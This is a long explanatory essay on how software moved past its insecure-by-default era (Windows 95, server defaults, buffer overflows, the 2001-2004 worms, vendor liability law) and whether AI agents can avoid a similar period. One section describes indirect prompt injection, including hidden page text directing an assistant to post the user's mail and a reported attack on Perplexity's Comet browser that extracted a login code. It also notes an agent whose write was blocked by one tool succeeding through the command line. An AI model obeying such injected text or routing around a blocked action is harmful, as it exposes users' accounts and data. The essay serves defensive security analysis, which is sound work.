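# What ended software's insecure-by-default era, and whether AI agents can skip it

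## What does "insecure by default" mean for software and for AI agents?

Software is insecure by default when a person who installs it and changes no settings is open to known kinds of attack. Much of the mass-market software of the 1990s was like this. Operating systems came with risky features switched on, and many programs had coding errors that let a stranger take over the machine. This changed unevenly over many years, starting around 2002. AI agents are language models connected to tools that let them read outside content and take actions for a user. Several security writers have compared them with the personal computers of the 1990s, which raises the question of whether agents must go through the same long period of harm.

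A default is the value a setting has until someone changes it, and most users change very little. The definition above therefore concerns the user's position, whatever the cause. A vendor may have left on a feature that could be off, a programmer may have made a mistake in code that runs from the first day, or the design may contain no barrier at all, so that no setting would help. The remedy depends on the cause. A vendor can switch a feature off in the next release, but a design without barriers may need to be replaced.

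### PCs and servers in the late 1990s

Windows 95 had the latter kind of design. Any program could do anything to any data on the computer, according to Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 essay that compares AI agents with the PCs of that time. Windows 95 had to run programs written for its predecessor MS-DOS, which was designed in the early 1980s, and developers routinely relied on this open access. Microsoft's *Windows 95 Security* explains how to set access rights, but these governed what other people on a network could do with shared files and did not protect programs on the same machine from each other.

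*Windows 95 defenses against installers that overwrite a file* (2026), by the Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen, illustrates how hard it was to take such access away. Programs of the period often carried their own copies of Windows components, and their installers were supposed to replace a component only with a newer version. Many overwrote whatever was there, and so put old components into a new system. Microsoft first tried blocking them. Some installers then quit, others asked the user what to do, and a few restarted the computer and overwrote the file before Windows could block them. In the end, Windows 95 let every installer overwrite the files and afterwards restored the damaged ones from a hidden folder. A virus could overwrite files as freely as these legitimate products did.

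Servers had a different problem, which was that they often ran services their administrators didn't need. A service is a program that waits for requests from the network, and each running service gives outsiders a place to send input. Together, these places make up the system's attack surface. According to Oracle's *Solaris for ISPs Administration Guide*, Sun's Unix system Solaris came with most services switched on, on the assumption that a typical server needed them. Administrators at internet providers then spent hours switching off the ones they didn't use, such as finger, which gave out information about a machine's users. *Secure By Default*, a slide from the OpenBSD project, describes the opposite policy for its own Unix-type system, in which only critical services run until the administrator enables more. The slide also claims four years without a remotely exploitable hole in the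 default installation, a record that doesn't cover anything the administrator enables later.

In 2001, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and an FBI-led centre for protecting infrastructure published a list of the top 20 security threats. eWeek's *Users Take Heat in Security Vulnerability List* reported that default installations ranked first among the general vulnerabilities, which affect every operating system. The previous year's list had not mentioned default installations. *SANS Top Vulnerabilities* (Cherry, 2001) observed that the general entries mostly concerned how people set up and ran their machines rather than any specific technology.

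The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, connected ordinary machines to the internet as bait, without advertising them, and recorded the attacks. Between April and December 2000, intruders attacked seven default installations of Red Hat 6.2, a version of Linux, within three days of connection, according to The Register's *Hacking activity at all-time high* (2001). The group put the life expectancy of such a server at under 72 hours. The fastest break-in took 15 minutes, according to conference notes kept at ibiblio. A Windows 98 PC lasted 24 hours, but the researchers had switched on sharing of its main drive, according to Symantec's *Know Your Enemy*, so this figure describes a common home set-up, not a default one. The sample was small, with about three machines running at a time, and the group warned that its findings were specific to its own network.

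Four years later, unpatched Linux systems lasted much longer, surviving for three months on average, according to The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2004). InformationWeek's *Honeypot Project Finds Unpatched Linux PCs Stay Secure Online For Months* reported that older versions were still compromised more often, which the group attributed to the newer versions' safer default settings. That explanation is plausible, though a shift in attackers' attention to Windows would have produced a similar result.

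### How input takes control of a program

The most common attack on the Honeynet's Intel machines used a buffer overflow in a Linux file-sharing service. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory, and it overflows when a program writes past its end. Aleph One's *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, published in the hacker magazine Phrack in 1996, is the classic explanation.

Programs consist of functions, pieces of code that call one another. When one function calls another, the processor stores in memory the address of the instruction to return to afterwards. In C programs, this return address sits close to the called function's temporary data. Suppose a function sets aside 8 bytes for a user's name, one byte per character, and copies in whatever arrives from the network without checking its length. If 16 letters arrive, the result on a 32-bit Intel machine looks roughly like this:

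| Place in memory | What belongs there | What is there after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1 to 8 | The user's name | AAAAAAAA |
| Bytes 9 to 12 | A bookkeeping value of the calling function | AAAA |
| Bytes 13 to 16 | The return address | AAAA |

When the function ends, the processor reads the last four bytes as an address and goes there. Four letter As form a meaningless address, so the program crashes. Aleph One demonstrates this with a 16-byte block and about 250 letters. An attacker instead chooses four bytes that point to a place in memory that the attacker's input has also filled with machine instructions. The processor runs those instructions with whatever rights the program had, so input that was supposed to be a name controls what the computer does next.

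An overflow in a service that runs on every default installation also makes worms possible. A worm is a program or text that copies itself between systems without further help from its author. Machines with the same defaults accept the same malicious input, so each infected machine can infect others. Several worms spread across the internet this way between 2001 and 2004.

### What an agent is, and how a web page can steer it

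The US standards agency NIST defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The scaffolding is ordinary code. It passes text to the model, reads the reply, carries out any action requested in the reply (such as opening a file or sending a message), returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, came out in November 2025 and spread rapidly (Krebs on Security, 2026).

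Agents have the usual weaknesses of software, including errors in memory management. NIST distinguishes these from the new risks that come from an agent's model. A weakness in how the trained model behaves is called a model-level vulnerability. The most important one here is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection is indirect when the text is in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form before agents were in wide use. In one of its tests, an instruction hidden in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led the model to a second instruction in search results.

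In a typical attack, a user asks the agent to summarize a web page. An attacker has added text to the page, perhaps in a reader's comment or in white letters on a white background, instructing any assistant that reads it to look up something in the user's mailbox and post it publicly. The scaffolding passes the user's request and the page to the model together as text. The model can't reliably distinguish the user's words from the attacker's, so it may treat the attacker's instruction as part of its task and request the mail tool. The scaffolding then runs the tool, which can open the mailbox because the user is already logged in.

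In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack of this type that they carried out in 2025 against Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. They used a Reddit comment to obtain a test user's email address and one-time login code, and the user only asked for a summary. Browsers have long prevented one website from reading what another shows the user, but that rule gave no protection because the agent acted with the user's privileges on every site. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) calls the hijacked agent a "confused deputy", an older security engineering term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person.

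Prompt injection resembles a buffer overflow in that outside content takes control of the system. But an overflow can be fixed by making the function check the input's length before copying it, whereas in the summary case the scaffolding may contain no coding error to fix.

The attack surface also differs. An administrator could switch off the finger service and lose very little, but an agent's attack surface includes every text it may read, and a mail assistant has to read mail to be useful. Safe defaults still protect people who never turn the agent features on. GeekWire's *How Microsoft is betting on AI agents in Windows* reported that Microsoft ships these features switched off, with a warning about their security implications. For everyone else, the model-level vulnerability remains, so they need either a model that resists injection or a system-level defence, which is a restriction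 that ordinary code outside the model enforces regardless of what the model outputs.

### The Windows 95 comparison

Second Thoughts bases the comparison on three features of Windows 95. It appealed to a broad public, which made it a tempting target. It ran general-purpose software, so Microsoft could hardly stop malicious programs from doing what useful programs also did. And it had to stay compatible with existing software, so Microsoft couldn't close off access without breaking thousands of programs that millions of people used. Attackers and defenders were left to keep adapting to each other. Early viruses attached themselves to the end of program files, and antivirus products looked for files that had grown. The Chernobyl virus then hid its code in unused gaps inside the file, and it infected sixty million computers by an estimate the essay cites.

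Agents also have many potential users and very general abilities. The third feature carries over only in altered form, because agents have no old programs to keep running. Instead, their usefulness depends on open access. The more mail, documents and accounts an agent can reach, the more it can do for its user and for anyone who hijacks it. The author notes that the known techniques for building safer agents either severely restrict their use or only make attacks take more work.

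Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, whose author worked on early versions of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, offers another comparison. The browser's ActiveX feature let websites call components that Microsoft had designed for use inside Windows. It allowed developers to build richer pages, but it was a security disaster. ActiveX is arguably a closer parallel to agents than Windows 95 as a whole, because Microsoft, like agent vendors, gave untrusted outside content a path to tools meant for trusted callers.

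A more systematic comparison supports the resemblance. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. Only 11 carried over intact and 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separate levels of privilege or an activity log that the logged program cannot alter. In one experiment, an agent's file tool refused to write to a file, but the same write succeeded through the command line, which recalls the installers of 1995. The paper's explanation is that operating-system designers added each protection in response to attacks, assuming that a running program may be hostile, while the makers of agents treated the model as a cooperative component.

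Second Thoughts says the comparison fails because secure operating-system design was already a mature science in 1995, whereas for secure AI, "We don't know how to do that", even in principle. The difficulty in 1995 was moving Windows users and programs onto a secure system. Microsoft had been selling one, Windows NT, since 1993, but the move lasted until Windows XP became common in the 2000s.

Not everyone would accept this. Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security*, a blog post of March 2026, likens agents to the still older DOS machines, where code and data shared one unprotected memory, and predicts that both the threats and the defences of past decades will return. Whether such defences suit agents depends largely on what one wants to secure. Operating systems limited the damage an untrustworthy program could do, without making the program itself trustworthy. *Toward Securing AI Agents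 Like Operating Systems* (2026) applies this idea to agents by treating the model as an untrusted user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise relies on established principles for untrusted components, including least privilege (a component gets only the permissions its task requires) and complete mediation (a separate monitor checks every request).

On this view, an equivalent of the secure designs of 1995 exists for agents, at least in outline, but it is hard to apply. On a phone or a server, someone with technical knowledge decides what a program may access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that with an agent, there is often only a user who types a request in everyday language and may know nothing about security. Agents that operate a browser or a whole computer fit such schemes particularly badly.

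Comparing software with AI agents raises questions that need different kinds of evidence. What made ordinary software safer is a historical question, and the candidate explanations include worms, customer pressure, new development practices, the law and safer programming languages. How much of this carries over to agents is largely a technical question. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most respondents to NIST's request thought the established principles remain relevant but need adapting.

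Whether agents can avoid a long damaging period also depends on timing and incentives, because a remedy that exists may still take years to reach users. Personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s, and viruses became a serious problem 10 to 15 years later. Second Thoughts expects a much shorter grace period for agents, which Li and colleagues estimate acquired most of the functions of an operating system within about three years. In March 2026, a Hooked on Mnemonics post argued that most conditions for a large agent worm (trust, connectivity and the ability to execute actions) already existed, and that only the number of interconnected agents was still too small.

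## Why did insecure software sell, and did lawsuits change that?

In 1995, Microsoft was already selling a more secure system than Windows 95, so ignorance alone can't explain why insecure software dominated the market. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings.

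### Who pays for a security failure

Anderson gives the example of cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless until epidemics of fraud hit them. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but few comparisons come this close to isolating the effect of liability.

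Insecure software can harm people who don't use it, because an infected computer can attack strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computer, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from taking part in an attack on Amazon or Microsoft.

An example with invented numbers shows what this means for a software maker. Suppose a fix costs the maker $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm. The maker would bear $1 million of that harm itself, perhaps through support calls and lost sales, while customers and strangers would bear the other $99 million. The fix would leave society $90 million better off and the maker $9 million worse off, so a maker that looks only at profit won't carry it out. Informed customers or a duty to compensate victims could reverse that decision:

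| Situation (all figures invented) | What the fix is worth to the maker | Result after paying $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| The maker bears only its own share of the harm | $1 million | Loss of $9 million |
| Customers recognise the fix and together pay $20 million more for it | $21 million | Gain of $11 million |
| The maker has to compensate all victims | $100 million | Gain of $90 million |

In this example, the fix pays for itself if the maker bears more than a tenth of the harm.

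### Why customers did not reward security

Customers could in principle have solved much of the problem by paying more for safer products. One obstacle was that information technology markets favour whoever gets in early. A product is worth more to each user when more people use it, the first copy costs far more to make than later ones, and switching systems is expensive. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a vendor that delays a release to remove flaws may lose the whole market. Anderson therefore considers the philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational.

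An operating system also needs programs to win that race, so its vendor has to please developers, and mandatory security makes their work harder. Anderson gives this as the reason for the weak protection in Windows 95 and 98. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with full administrator rights or needed equally powerful services.

Customers might still have paid for safety if they could recognise it. Anderson borrows economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Suppose sellers offer 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will pay $2,000. At that price nobody offers a good car, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers face the same difficulty. Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability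 for Vendors of Insecure Software*, points out that vendors generally ship programs only as machine code, which even programmers find virtually unintelligible, so only the vendor knows how secure the product is.

Independent testing is the usual answer to this problem, but testers respond to incentives too. Under the US government's Orange Book, a set of security criteria for computer systems, the government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the evaluator, which gave them a reason to look for a lenient one. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore as writing that some schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than random ones.

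The history of the Orange Book also shows a limit of the lemons argument. The US government demanded secure systems and industry produced them, according to the National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002), but agencies refused to buy them because they were slower and did less than ordinary products. The secure systems also came to market later, and some certified ones couldn't connect to a network. The agencies had an official label to go by and still preferred features. Better information would have helped only as far as customers cared about security, and a customer has little reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers.

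### Why courts rarely made software makers pay

Compensation was the other possible remedy. An American customer who loses money because of insecure software can sue for breach of contract or under tort law, which covers negligence and other wrongs outside a contract.

The software licence is usually an obstacle to a contract claim. Most courts have treated software as goods under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for commercial dealings. The code lets sellers disclaim implied warranties and limit the remedy to a repair or a refund. Scott gives the example of Mesa, an office supply company that sued for more than $2 million, claiming that defective software had driven it into bankruptcy. A federal appeals court agreed in 1991 that the disclaimers in the contract ruled out any payment. Judges can set aside a term they consider unconscionable, for instance when a powerful seller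 imposes a standard form on a buyer who can't assess a complex product. But *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) observes that courts routinely enforce the disclaimers even in such take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

Negligence claims face the economic loss rule, under which someone who carelessly causes purely financial loss, with no related injury or property damage, normally owes nothing in tort. Musser describes two justifications for the rule. It prevents a momentary oversight from leading to almost unlimited claims by strangers, and it leaves parties to a contract to negotiate their own remedies in advance. Most software can cause only financial loss, for example by exposing data or shutting down a business's computers, so the rule gives its makers near immunity from negligence claims.

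The immunity isn't complete. Courts have let cases proceed when software in a physical product injured someone, as when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. The rule also varies by state. In 2014, a court hearing claims over the data breach at the retailer Target reviewed the law of eleven states and concluded that the rule did not, on its face, bar the claims in six of them.

Proving cause is also difficult, because it is a criminal who exploits the flaw and does the damage. The plaintiff has to show that the loss would not have happened without the vendor's negligence, or at least that the negligence was a substantial factor, and the user may have contributed by not using the available protections. Even then, a third party's crime normally relieves the careless party of responsibility unless the crime was "highly foreseeable". Scott cites a ruling that a manufacturer of fertiliser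 and blasting caps was not liable for the bombing of a federal building, since it could assume that other people would not commit such crimes. Scott thinks software vendors have a weaker defence, because websites constantly report flaws in particular products, which makes their exploitation easier to foresee.

If more cases had got past these obstacles, software vendors could not have relied on the industry's low standards as a complete defence. In a 1932 case about lost barges, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a radio that could receive weather forecasts, even though few tugs had one.

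The barriers have lasted. After a ransomware outbreak in 2017, Fortune (2017) still pointed to licences as the best explanation of why Microsoft wasn't liable as a car maker would be. According to Inside Class Actions' *Multiple Claims Dismissed from Putative Class Action Involving Cyber Attack* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed most claims by Western Digital customers over flaws that they said had let hackers delete data from their storage devices. Another suit concerned processors that Intel sold while keeping their flaws confidential. Inside Privacy's *Court Dismisses Class Claims Related to Cyber Vulnerability Embargo* reports that the court dismissed the remaining claims because the plaintiffs alleged only that Intel had sold its product with "asymmetrical information" during a reasonable embargo. Anderson describes the lemons problem in almost the same terms, but the court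 did not consider this conduct unfair.

### The threats of 2002 and 2003

In January 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, suggested that lawmakers consider making vendors and operators of computer systems more liable for breaches, and requiring reports of breaches that could threaten critical functions of society. eWeek's *Study* noted that the council's report contained no specific sanctions.

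eWeek's *Software Liability Gaining Attention* reported that few victims had sued by then, but that legal experts predicted expensive consumer lawsuits like those against the tobacco companies. It also reported that Richard Clarke, President Bush's adviser on cyberspace security, was pressing for more government intervention, although most experts thought broad regulation would be hard to implement.

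The security specialist Bruce Schneier made the economic case for liability in an April 2002 newsletter, which Scott quotes at length. He argued that a vendor that ignored security would get some bad press and perhaps lose a few customers, while one that took it seriously would face large expenses, reduced functionality and later releases. A smart vendor would therefore talk a lot about security and do as little as possible. Schneier concluded that vendors would invest in secure development only if the law held them responsible for vulnerabilities. His *Information Security and Liabilities* (2008) still described liability as the market force that would improve software.

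*CyberInsecurity*, a September 2003 paper by Daniel Geer and colleagues, blamed the structure of the market. Most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so the same viruses and worms could strike most of them at once. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, published the paper. Hicks (2003), in *Lawsuit Takes on Microsoft Security Flaws*, summarized the paper as urging governments, businesses and home users to move away from Microsoft's software.

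The claim that such a "monoculture" weakens security was open to dispute. Hahn and Layne-Farrar's *The Law and Economics of Software Security* (2006) reports another scholar's conclusion that a mix of platforms is not necessarily safer and can create serious problems of its own. In any case, the market hardly changed, and Windows still had about 95 percent of the operating-system market in February 2006, according to figures Scott cites.

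About a week after the paper appeared, and after a summer of damaging worms, a Californian user, Marcy Hamilton, filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in Los Angeles. She alleged unfair competition and violations of consumer law, objecting both to the flaws in Microsoft's software and to how the company handled them. According to Directions on Microsoft's *Security, Patents Occupy Legal Front* (2003), her main complaints were that the company's security bulletins were hard to find and understand, and that its patches were too complicated to install. As a result, she argued, hackers learned about each flaw while ordinary users did nothing.

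Directions on Microsoft found the suit interesting because it was the first to challenge the liability terms of Microsoft's licences since a court found that the company had a monopoly in desktop operating systems. The monopoly could have helped Hamilton, since unequal bargaining power is one ground for setting aside a disclaimer. InternetNews' *Is Microsoft Liable for Software Breaches?* reported that Microsoft blamed the damage on "criminal acts" rather than vulnerabilities in its products. OSNews thought Microsoft's best chance of winning was at certification, when a court decides whether a case can go ahead on behalf of a whole class of users.

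OODA Loop's *Product Liability Lawsuits Are New Threat to Microsoft* reports that legal experts saw the case as an attempt to bring software under product liability law and expected more suits to follow. The attempt failed, and the case's end drew far less attention than its filing. In 2008 Scott was still asking why courts did not hold vendors liable for insecure code.

### The case against liability

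The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, defended the existing rules. Contracts govern financial losses and product liability law governs physical harm, so in its view the law does not treat software entirely differently from other products. It also argued that alternatives to political mandates would adapt better as threats grew. This defence is strongest for large customers with lawyers. Third parties attacked by an infected machine have no contract with the vendor, and a consumer who clicks "I accept" has no good way to assess the risk.

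A stronger argument is that flaws are hard to find. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or one percent of them, and so has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 and ten percent, but the stated hours yield a tenth of that.) If vendors had to pay for every exploited flaw, careful companies would pay along with careless ones.

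A negligence standard would avoid this by requiring only reasonable care, but people disagree about how burdensome that would be. Scott mentions commentators who think security is fairly cheap, because most hackers use known flaws that a first-year student could learn to fix. But Schneier expected vendors to drop features, which customers had shown they wanted, and to lengthen development, which would presumably hurt small companies most.

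Musser criticizes most reform proposals for making vendors liable only for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) and not for other errors. In 2017, Russian-sponsored hackers slipped the NotPetya malware into accounting software from the Ukrainian company Linkos Group, which almost certainly couldn't have stopped them. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, apparently rushed and untested, that disabled computers around the world. Each incident caused losses of about $10 billion. Under most proposals, Linkos could be liable but CrowdStrike could not, because no attacker was involved in its failure. These proposals might also lead vendors to rush out patches that fix minor vulnerabilities but introduce new errors.

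Open-source authors pose a further problem because they let anyone use their code for free, so they may have no income from it to cover damages. Musser would allow claims only from parties who have a contract with the developer or something close to one, as with professional malpractice, which would protect most open-source authors from lawsuits. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in 2019, instead proposed in its 2020 report to make the "final goods assembler", the company that puts the finished product together, liable for attacks on known vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched. A company that built open-source code into its product would then be responsible for such vulnerabilities in that code.

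Other reformers wanted a new kind of legal claim. The law professors Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig proposed a tort of "negligent enablement of cybercrime", according to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series that favours holding vendors at least partly accountable, concedes that a coherent liability system is hard to design when one vulnerability can harm an unknown number of people. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for liability legislation in March 2023. Musser found that, as of late 2025, courts and legislators had left the law on vendor liability largely unchanged.

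### Laws that reached the companies holding data

The law did put pressure on companies that keep other people's personal information. SB 1386, a California law that took effect in 2003, requires a company to tell Californians when a security breach has exposed their information. The National Research Council observed in 2002 that organisations prefer to conceal attacks, because publicity can undermine public confidence and make managers look bad. A duty to notify makes the company bear some of the harm that a breach does to the public.

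But a breach notice identifies the company that lost the data, which may have bought the flawed program from someone else. Hamilton did try to use the notification law against Microsoft, but it was an awkward fit because the complaint was mainly about how Microsoft announced and repaired flaws in software running on its customers' computers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has penalized companies that failed to take reasonable care of their systems. When the hotel group Wyndham challenged the agency's authority, a federal appeals court accepted in 2015 that at least some inadequate security can be an unfair business practice. Musser cites a 2024 review of 47 FTC cases by Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin, which suggests that the agency has consistently insisted on the same minimum practices. However, the FTC acts only sporadically, its actions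 do not compensate victims, and its authority over security practices remains in doubt.

Software makers faced more legal risk when they made promises. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, sued the software company SolarWinds over its security. In 2024 a court let the agency pursue its claim that SolarWinds had made misleading statements about its practices, but rejected its argument that existing statutes themselves impose security requirements. A 2021 executive order made federal contractors attest to their security practices, and a violation may lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. In both cases a company is responsible for what it said about its security, so one that promises nothing is much safer. Scott notes that vendors carefully avoid specific promises about what their software will do.

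Pressure on data holders may still have led them to push vendors for more secure software. As Scott reads the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives of public companies had to certify that their computer systems were secure and risked prison if they were wrong, while the vendors of those systems had no such duty. That gave executives strong reason to demand more from suppliers. In 2003 the US government also introduced a model contract with specific security requirements for its vendors. It is unclear how much safer this pressure from buyers made the software.

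### Did the threat of liability move any vendor?

The threat of liability can lead a software maker to fix its product even without a court judgment. In the invented example above, suppose the maker believes there is a probability *p* that courts or Congress will make it pay for the other $99 million of harm. The fix is then worth 1 + 99*p* million dollars to the maker, which exceeds the $10 million cost once *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. An estimate that high would not have been absurd in 2002, given the predictions of tobacco-style lawsuits.

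The timing at Microsoft offers some circumstantial support. eWeek's *Security* noted that Bill Gates declared security a top priority in the same month that the National Research Council published its report. But the council only asked lawmakers to consider liability, and the worms of 2001 are a more obvious explanation for Gates's change of mind. Hamilton's lawsuit came more than a year and a half later, too late to have caused it.

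Vendors responded to the legal threat most clearly by seeking better legal protection. eWeek described them as guarding against private lawsuits and government action, and cited the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a proposed model law on software contracts. Only Virginia and Maryland passed it, and its sponsors withdrew their support in 2003.

Some systems also became safer though their developers were unlikely to be sued. OpenBSD's developers, who give their system away, had switched off all but critical services by default. Hardening therefore didn't require fear of liability, though that fear could have mattered more to a company with Microsoft's wealth and market share.

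Evidence that the threat of lawsuits mattered would be something like a budget decision that refers to expected claims, or faster security improvements at the vendors most exposed to lawsuits. Without such evidence, the threat is at most a plausible extra pressure. It also didn't fix the underlying incentives. After the 2023 strategy, the Atlantic Council reported the view that customers still couldn't evaluate the security of software and that manufacturers still paid few of the costs of insecurity. The cash-machine comparison, where American banks bore the burden of proof in actual disputes with their customers, remains better evidence that liability changes behaviour.

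## Did the worms of 2001 to 2004 force the change?

A worm spread across the internet in 1988 without changing how companies made software, though worms are the most obvious explanation for Microsoft's change of course in 2002. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris released a 99-line program that copied itself between Sun and VAX computers and brought machines across the United States to a halt overnight. Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, estimates that it affected 6 to 10 percent of all computers on the internet. No other worm reached that scale for 13 years.

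The US Defense Department responded by funding an emergency team, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of attacks and sent warnings. Other organisations set up similar teams. Vendors fixed the flaws Morris had used but otherwise carried on as before. One of those flaws was a buffer overflow in the finger service, and about a decade later Sun's Solaris still came with finger enabled by default.

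### Five worms in three years

Between July 2001 and May 2004, five large worms spread through Microsoft's products. Researchers counted infected machines mainly by monitoring blocks of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that does is probably infected and probing at random. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, used this method for the Code Red worm, and *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), used it for Slammer. The Nimda figure comes from *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), and covers only machines that attacked one laboratory. The Blaster figure is Microsoft's count, given in Lemos's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*. For Sasser there are only rough estimates, reported by Tech Monitor and by Network Computing in *Fast-Spreading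 Worm Has Infected As Many As 1 Million PCs* (2004).

| Worm | Start | Way in | How long a patch had been out | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | Buffer overflow in IIS, Microsoft's web server | Under a month | 359,000 within 14 hours |
| Nimda | September 2001 | Five routes, including an IIS flaw, email and shared folders | Months (the IIS flaw dated from 2000) | 63,000 seen at one laboratory |
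| Slammer | January 2003 | Buffer overflow in SQL Server, Microsoft's database | Six months | At least 75,000 |
| Blaster | August 2003 | Buffer overflow in a Windows service for requests from other computers | 26 days | About 10 million in the first few months |
| Sasser | Around 1 May 2004 | Flaw in the Windows component that handles logins | Under three weeks | 40,000 to 1 million |

The counts for Blaster and Sasser are the least certain. Paxson refers to hundreds of thousands of Blaster infections, far fewer than Microsoft's 10 million. The gap is probably due in part to firewalls, which hide many infected machines from sensors outside them. The high Sasser estimate may count some home PCs several times, because many got a new IP address whenever they reconnected. The low estimate corrects for this.

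Code Red sent web servers a request that overflowed a buffer in IIS. Each infected machine then sent the same request to about 11 other addresses per second. In the first version, a programming error made all copies try the same addresses in the same order, so the worm mostly found machines it had already infected. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and at its peak infected more than 2,000 machines a minute.

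Staniford and colleagues describe this growth with an equation from the study of epidemics:

da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines the worm has infected, *t* is the time in hours, and *K* is the number of new victims one infected machine finds per hour at the start. The factor (1 − *a*) slows the growth as fewer uninfected machines remain. On 19 July, *K* was about 1.8, so the number of infected machines at first doubled roughly every 23 minutes. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. The whole worm fitted into a single data packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

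### Why patches didn't stop them

Microsoft had published a patch before each of these worms appeared, but users had to find and install it themselves. Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st, which gave owners 11 days to repair their machines. When the worm returned on 1 August, *K* had fallen to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred from this drop that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines, since a random probe finds a victim less often when fewer machines are vulnerable.

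Moore, Shannon and claffy measured patching directly and found less progress. From 24 July they probed 10,000 of the previously infected machines each day. Despite national news coverage, only about 32 percent had the patch when the worm came back. The second outbreak raised the share to 64 percent. These probes are better evidence on patching than *K*, which also falls when people disconnect a machine or block its traffic.

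Many owners probably didn't know that the patch applied to them. The number of infected machines rose sharply at around eight each morning and fell as people went home. Companies leave their real web servers on at night, so the researchers suspected that these were office PCs whose users didn't know they were running a web server. They questioned whether vendors should switch on software without the user's knowledge. Even Microsoft had trouble keeping its machines patched, as the parts of the network with the most infected machines belonged to the company.

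Slammer is the clearest case. The British researcher David Litchfield found the flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server, and Microsoft released a patch in the summer of 2002. Litchfield estimated that by January 2003 owners had patched fewer than one in ten servers. The same flaw was in a smaller version of the database that other companies built into their products, so some victims may not have realised they were running SQL Server. The worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but prevented hardly any infections. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, airline flights and the data terminals of an emergency call centre.

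Patching during an outbreak was difficult for other reasons too. Code Red infected many machines while their owners were still installing the fix. Sasser made PCs restart before they could finish downloading the patch. Blaster's author programmed infected machines to flood the Microsoft site that distributed updates. So a patch that depends on each user's initiative protects mainly attentive users, and other users' machines can still be used to attack everyone else.

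### The pressure on Microsoft in 2001

At the start of 2001, security had little standing inside Microsoft. Christopher Budd, who joined its security response centre that April, recalls in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* that the centre was part of the Windows Server marketing organisation. Its staff kept a list of the excuses product teams gave for not fixing flaws, such as "It's just a theoretical issue". Cherry (2001) writes in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that Microsoft had appeared in public to believe it was simply a larger target than its competitors and had no greater duty to improve.

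Once the worms spread, this attitude began to hurt Microsoft. According to Lemos, Nimda was hard to remove from a company's network, so Microsoft got more and longer support calls. Journalists attacked Microsoft for putting features before security, and Code Red reached the evening television news. Steve Lipner, who ran the response to both worms, recalls "a lot of embarrassment and a lot of customer upset" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

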